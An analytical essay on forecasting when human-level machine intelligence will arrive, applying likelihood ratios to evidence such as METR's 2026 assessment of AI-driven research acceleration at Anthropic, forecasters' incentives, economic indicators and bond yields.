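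Forecasts of slow progress did best on economic growth and jobs. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and it hasn't. Todd mentions this but gives it little weight when he concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. It was an easy forecast, because the economy seldom changes much in 18 months and companies take time to adopt new tools. Still, HLMI by definition does people's work more cheaply than they do, so a scorecard for HLMI forecasts should include questions about work. Todd includes one such question, and the error was small. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

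Many forecasters expect fast progress in AI to have only a moderate effect on the economy by 2030. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of economists, AI specialists and superforecasters. In the survey's "rapid" progress scenario, AI completes years of research in days. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance by 2030, and expected that if it happened, the share of US adults in the labour force would fall from about 62% to 59%. These answers will test the slow forecasters better than Todd's 18 months, because five years gives AI more time to affect employment.

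### What the forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders raise money on what they say AI will soon do, so predicting an early date can help them. Academic researchers risk more by predicting a date that is too early than one that is too late, because colleagues remember failed predictions like Simon's better than excessive caution. That risk should matter less in AI Impacts' survey than in public, because the results don't show who gave which answer. Critics such as Marcus write for readers who want to hear that AI is overrated, while Todd's readers want news of AGI. Superforecasters earn their reputations on short-range questions, and nobody can reward them for a good forecast about 2050 until that year.

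A forecast that suits the forecaster's interests may have other explanations, so the motive alone doesn't justify discounting it. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's newsletter, notes that AI experts expected AI to raise growth more than other groups did, and attributes this partly to "talking your own book", or promoting what one has invested in. That could be true, but AI experts may also know more about AI than the others, or less about economies. To tell these explanations apart, one could compare people with the same knowledge but different stakes, such as company researchers and former colleagues who have sold their shares.

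Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of the work they do now. The staff have a financial interest in AI, but both groups could be right about their own jobs. Much of the staff's work is programming, which AI already does well, while many US workers are nurses, drivers or cooks.

How much a forecaster's stake in a claim should reduce trust in it depends on whether others can check the claim. Suppose a chief executive would announce "AGI within three years" 90% of the time if the company's unreleased results pointed that way, and 60% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the announcement should raise a listener's probability of AGI within three years from 20% to only about 27%, even if the listener treats the results as decisive. If an outsider with access to the same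 results would say it 50% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, the ratio is 10, and the outsider's statement should raise the probability from 20% to 71%. The executive's stake makes the announcement weak evidence for an early date, not evidence for a late one.

If the executive publishes the results, listeners can check the data instead of relying on the announcement, and the executive's interest is a reason to check carefully. In an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the laboratory pays her. The same standard applies to a critic who calls a result hype. Marcus gave readers nothing to check when he dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, so they could judge the dismissal only by his record and interests.

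### From slow benchmark forecasts to HLMI

Forecasters who underestimated the pace of benchmark progress probably also expect HLMI too late, but how much too late depends on how much of the remaining work goes faster than they expected and whether its parts can be done at the same time. FrontierMath scores rose in 13 months about as far as Todd had expected them to rise in roughly five years. Suppose a forecaster made an error of that size and expects HLMI in 2050, 24 years from now. If all the remaining work goes four times as fast as expected, HLMI arrives in 2032. If only half of it does, and the other half follows at the expected pace, HLMI arrives in 2041. If the two halves happen at the same time and the slower one takes until 2050 by itself, HLMI still arrives in 2050.

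Mathematics and programming belong in the fast half, since a computer can check the answers. The slow half might include physical work and research judgement, on which METR found that models still did poorly. A surprisingly early benchmark result can also mean that the benchmark required less general ability than people thought, as happened with chess. In that case, the forecaster should move the benchmark's date a lot but the HLMI date only a little.

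Todd's experience with mathematics is evidence against explaining away every result like this. He had expected AI to show a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is partly why he gave it only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. People who expected HLMI late because they thought AI would master tests long before it could make discoveries now have a specific reason to move their forecasts earlier. Those who expected it late because of robotics, or because some jobs depend on skills that are hard to test, have learned much less from these results.

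The slow half could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts had already given 20%. The superforecasters therefore seem to have thought that even AI this good at research would probably not speed up progress that much.

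## Weighing evidence for or against a particular year

New evidence should raise a forecaster's odds on 2030 over 2050 only to the extent that the evidence was more probable if 2030 is right than if 2050 is right. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the evidence's probability if 2030 is right by its probability if 2050 is right. If the ratio is 1, the forecaster should leave the odds between the two years unchanged, however dramatic the evidence looks.

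### An invented study

Suppose the fast view is that HLMI will arrive by 2030, and the slow view is that it will take decades longer. A reader gives the fast view 20% and the slow view 80%, which makes the odds 1 to 4. A research group then reports that AI has doubled the pace of research at a laboratory. Before the study, people who held the fast view gave this result a 40% chance, and people who held the slow view gave it 4%. The rule for updating is:

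new odds = old odds × (probability under the fast view ÷ probability under the slow view)

The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 4, or 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the probability of the fast view rises to 71%. It rises even though supporters of the fast view thought the result would probably not happen, because the result was ten times less likely under the slow view.

If the study had found no doubling, the same figures would have required the reader to lower the probability of the fast view from 20% to 14%, because that outcome had a 60% probability under the fast view and 96% under the slow view. A reader who would have explained away that result isn't justified in raising the probability by the full amount when the study does find a doubling.

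Studies can also be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault, such as a poor measure, would make this study report a doubling regardless of the truth. The probability of the report is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%, under the fast view, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6%, under the slow view. The ratio of these probabilities drops from 10 to 3.4, and the probability of the fast view rises only to 46%. A small chance of error matters this much because a real doubling is so unlikely under the slow view. If the slow view is right, about three in four reports of a doubling would result from the fault.

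### METR's study inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR, which also publishes the time-horizon chart, released a study of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

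METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the passages Zvi quotes, METR added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thought that in late 2025 other causes had probably played a large part.

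The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said its figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

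Much of the evidence concerns models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released its model Haiku 5.5. METR's later figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

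In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, for example, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that even a real fourfold speed-up of researchers' labour would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

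### The case for moving the date into 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The 1.7-fold figure also put AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although the group had judged earlier in the year that events were running behind it.

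A result that had a probability of less than 4% under a model allows a large change in a forecast. Observing something that had a probability of *p* can make a hypothesis at most 1/*p* times as probable, so 4% allows up to a 25-fold increase. But the result favours an early SAR only if it is more probable when SAR is near, however improbable it was under the model. There is good reason to think it is, since forecasters who expect SAR soon mostly do so because they expect AI to speed up AI research, and METR was trying to measure that speedup.

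The group also found that an early date doesn't depend on further acceleration. Without it, their simplest method, which extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to work on), gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

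Lifland and colleagues then returned to their August model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about as much as METR estimated. In those futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later again. This filtering is a form of the likelihood rule, since it leaves each hypothesis with only the share of its futures that fit the evidence.

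Greenblatt said before METR's report how far such evidence would move his forecast, so he could not have chosen the size of the update to suit the result. He thought a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely, but if he came to believe in one, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for a later milestone, which he calls AI R&D parity, would fall from five years to about 2.5. METR did not establish the fourfold figure, but the effect on progress he associated with it, 1.75, is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived. His estimates also suggest that moving a forecast by two or three years in response to such evidence is not absurd.

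### Reasons to move less

Most readers cannot check the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap".

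The redactions did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions, so Anthropic could not have changed the headline figure by removing evidence. But readers now have to decide whether to trust METR's judgement, because they can't assess the redacted data themselves. Zvi infers that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff were unsure how to combine them.

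It is also unclear which way Anthropic's interests would bias the figures. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up, but its safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a "dramatic acceleration", which gives it a reason to report less than two. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August document in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it called more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

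The index favours tasks that a computer can check, so progress on it could double while barely changing on work that needs judgement, which a SAR would also have to do. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a speed-up. But it saw reasons why its figure might instead be too low, such as the possibility that automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

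Earlier in 2026, other writers had offered explanations that did not involve AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not sustain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* added that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its own benchmarks. METR's study answers Todd's points, since it had data from several newer models and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. Tuning is harder to rule out with an index that Anthropic compiles.

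The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to rising inputs, since a laboratory that hires more researchers and runs more experiments may progress faster even if AI contributes nothing. This is a serious objection to the 80% guess, but Anthropic's inputs were already rising before October 2025, when progress was slower, so they could explain a doubling only if they had started rising faster. METR thought that such a speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in inputs other than training computation, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its report. But METR confidently ruled out only training computation, so faster growth in staff or in computing for experiments could account for more than the fifth of the speed-up that METR left for causes other than AI.

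The size of AI's contribution is sensitive to these doubts. Using the same calculation as above:

| Total speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 (a figure that would not surprise METR) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 (another that would not surprise METR) | 80% | 2.4 |

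Zvi says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the actual speed-up is 1.2 or 1.3, METR's study confirmed roughly what Greenblatt already thought, and he has little reason to change his forecast date.

Filtering a model also treats the measurement as correct. The February 2027 date for SAR depends on the 1.7 being right and the August model being otherwise sound. But the model gave 1.7 a low probability, which is a reason to suspect the model, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about where it had gone wrong. They did not adopt February 2027 as their own forecast, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Most of their other methods use data from the same company, so they provide less confirmation than the same number of independent methods would.

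A rough calculation shows how much depends on the study's reliability. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027, so he probably gave SAR no more than about 15% by the end of that year. Moving from 15% to above 50% requires a likelihood ratio of at least 5.7. With the invented example's 40% and 4%, the study provides that ratio only if the chance of a false report is below about 4%. If that chance is 10%, his forecast should rise only to 37%. Lifland had other evidence too, but someone relying mainly on METR's study would have to trust it a great deal to think SAR likely in 2027. Zvi's estimate of under 50%, "but not so far under", is easier to defend.

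Zvi also thinks that many people reacted too strongly because they had reacted too little before. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. A reader who had already accounted for that estimate and the Haiku figure should have given METR's result a high probability under almost any view. The likelihood ratio for that reader is close to 1, and treating the report as entirely new evidence would count the same speed-up twice.

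### What a quiet year shows

A year without HLMI is also evidence, but usually weak evidence. Suppose one view gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2%. A year without it has a probability of 90% under the faster view and 98% under the slower, so each such year multiplies the odds on the faster view by about 0.92. Ten such years multiply them by about 0.43. A reader who began with the two views equally likely would still give the faster one about 30%.

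People who mock forecasters every New Year because human-level machine intelligence has not arrived are therefore treating one year as stronger evidence than it is. But a year without it counts much more against a forecast that put most of the probability on that year. If one view gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 5%, a 2027 without SAR multiplies the odds of the first view relative to the second by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42. That single year would count against the AI Futures Project's new forecast about as much as ten years count against the steady 10% view, unless there had been a deliberate slowdown, which the forecast assumes will not happen.

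A year in which HLMI does not arrive usually still brings other evidence about when it will. In 2026, HLMI did not arrive, which slightly favours the slow view, but AI solved mathematical problems decades earlier than surveys had predicted. The second observation has a much larger likelihood ratio, so a forecaster could reasonably predict an earlier date at the end of the year than at the start.

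### Signs for and against arrival by 2030

An observation is most useful if forecasters have said in advance what they expect. Each row below starts from an expectation someone has stated. The thresholds in the last two columns are suggestions.

| Kind of work | Stated expectation | Would count for HLMI by 2030 | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided research | Lifland and colleagues: SAR likely in 2027. Zvi: surprising if nothing close to it exists by the end of 2028. Both assume no slowdown | By the end of 2028, AI runs a research programme for months without people choosing the experiments | By then, AI still needs human help with most week-long research tasks |
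| Work needing judgement | Marcus: AI will do fewer than eight of his ten bet tasks by the end of 2027 | AI does eight or more | AI does three or fewer |
| Physical work | Brooks: robots' dexterity in ordinary use will still be "pathetic" in 2036 | By 2029, robots do most care and repair jobs as cheaply as people | Robots still work mainly in factories and warehouses |
| Economic output | Cotra in 2020: transformative AI, with tenfold faster growth, has a 10% chance by 2031 | World output grows by more than 10% in a year | Growth stays on trend through 2029, although this is weak evidence |
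| Employment | Economists surveyed about 2030: the share of US adults in the labour force falls from 62% to 59% if AI progress is "rapid" | The share falls towards 59% without a recession or an ageing population to explain it | It stays near 62% even though AI does years of research in days |

AI research will provide the earliest test. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both dates pass and people still direct most of the work, forecasters who rely on AI speeding up its own development will have lost their main reason for an early date. In October 2026, METR's interviews still suggested that AI was mainly helping people rather than working alone.

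A SAR would raise the probability of HLMI by 2030, perhaps greatly, but it would not itself be HLMI, since machines would still have to learn to do physical work as cheaply as people. The row on robots is therefore the best test for someone who accepts the 2027 date for SAR but doubts that everything else will follow within three years. Brooks's prediction implies almost no chance of an early HLMI, so a dexterous, affordable robot in 2029 would be strong evidence against his view.

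### Fast capability and a slow economy

Some people think the economy already provides evidence for a late date. Hanania, a political commentator, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes it more puzzling that the expected growth and job losses have not appeared. A sceptic can go further and argue that companies have a strong incentive to use a machine that does an employee's work for less, so if few have replaced their employees, AI is probably much less capable than its test scores suggest.

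The usual reply is that adoption takes time, because companies have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators and learn which results they can trust. We can assess this reply with the likelihood rule by estimating how probable today's unremarkable economy was under the fast view. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached an annual rate of about $100 billion by July 2026, which is around a thousandth of world output. Even if that revenue triples every year, it will not pass 2% of world output until mid-2029. Both views therefore made normal growth in 2026 very likely. If the fast view gave it 90% and the slow view 98%, the ratio is 0.92, the same as for a single quiet year in the earlier example.

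Slow adoption could explain why HLMI has not yet changed the economy, but this explanation gets weaker as time passes. It also works less well for HLMI than for today's systems, because HLMI could do much of the work of installing itself. Suppose a company announces HLMI in 2028, and output and employment are still on their old trends in 2033. Slow adoption would then be a poor explanation, and a false announcement would be a better one. A forecaster who relies on slow adoption should state how long the delay could last, because otherwise no economic result could count against the forecast.

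AI companies adopt their own tools quickly, so the reply about slow adoption hardly applies to them. If Anthropic's products are as useful for research as its staff claim, its research should speed up within months. METR's finding is therefore better evidence about capability than national employment figures, despite the redactions.

### Bets and interest rates

Bets on when HLMI will arrive may reveal little more about people's beliefs than forecasts do, even though bettors lose money if they are wrong. The wager between Kapor and Kurzweil does show that both men thought they had a fair chance of winning, but the stakes are small for them and go to charity, and the bet brings them publicity. Someone who expects HLMI to make everyone rich, or to kill them, would also have little use for money won by betting that it will arrive.

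Prices on long-running bets can also stay wrong because correcting them earns so little. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if HLMI arrives within four years costs 10 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 5%. The trader can bet against it for 90 cents and expect to get back 95, a return of about 1.4% a year, which may be less than a savings account pays. Few people will tie up money for that, so the price can stay at 10 cents even if most traders think it is too high.

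Interest rates draw on a much larger market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect to be far richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors expected either outcome from AI, they would lend less, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. A standard formula for the rate is:

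*r* ≈ *δ* + *γg* + *m*

Here *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected consumption growth, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly risk of extinction. If *γ* is 1, expecting growth of 30% a year instead of 2% would raise *r* by 28 percentage points. In early 2023, real yields on long-term US government bonds were below 2%, and Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect such AI within thirty years.

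That conclusion is sound if it means that investors did not treat AI of this kind as likely. Bonds are much worse at revealing smaller probabilities. Suppose AI makes money almost worthless to its owner, through abundance or extinction, with probability *p* before a bond matures in *T* years. The bond's price falls by a fraction *p*, and its yield rises by about −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*:

| Chance before the bond matures | Rise in the yield on a 10-year bond | Rise in the yield on a 30-year bond |
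|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Government borrowing, an ageing population or a change in central-bank policy can move yields by a percentage point or more, so nobody could detect a 10% chance of transformative AI from a 30-year bond, though a 50% chance within ten years would be hard to miss. But the argument from interest rates applies only to AI that transforms the economy or ends it. If HLMI arrives and companies take twenty years to adopt it, rates might hardly change beforehand.

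Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Under the same theory, yields would have risen if each release had persuaded investors that transformative AI was near. But there were only a few releases, and an impressive model can still disappoint investors who had expected more.

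Bond prices reflect only what investors believe about AI, and investors may not have thought about HLMI. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who knows better could profit by betting that rates will rise. In principle they could, but they would make money only once other investors came to agree, and they could run out of funds while waiting. Most forecasters also underestimated AI progress after 2023, and investors had much the same public information. Low rates in 2023 are therefore modest evidence against a sudden transformation soon, and METR's direct measurements inside a laboratory should count for more.

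### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for experts to agree that HLMI is close will wait in vain. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. People reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm gives people little evidence of a fire and mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. He expected no event to make it socially acceptable in the same way to act on the prospect of AGI.

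Yudkowsky added that even inventors may not know how close they are to succeeding. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky expected AI researchers to keep seeing the difficulties in front of them, and to disagree about AGI until it was very near or had already arrived.

Anthropic's threshold is a good test of this because the company had set a doubling of progress as a warning sign in advance. When the figures came close, people disagreed about whether AI had reached it. Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read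 the November report as showing that Anthropic was past the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Zvi worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

Other events fit Yudkowsky's claim less well. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The leaders of rival companies had publicly agreed that progress might be too fast, which is closer to an alarm than Yudkowsky expected. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with them.

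If Yudkowsky is right, experts would be about as likely to disagree about the date if HLMI were three years away as if it were thirty. Their disagreement then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a sceptic can't use it as evidence that HLMI is far off, and someone who expects HLMI soon can't use it as evidence that everybody else has failed to notice. Yudkowsky's argument is against waiting for experts to agree, and individual observations can still be evidence for or against a date. A reader can do what Greenblatt did and write down, before a result is published, whether it would change their forecast and by how much.
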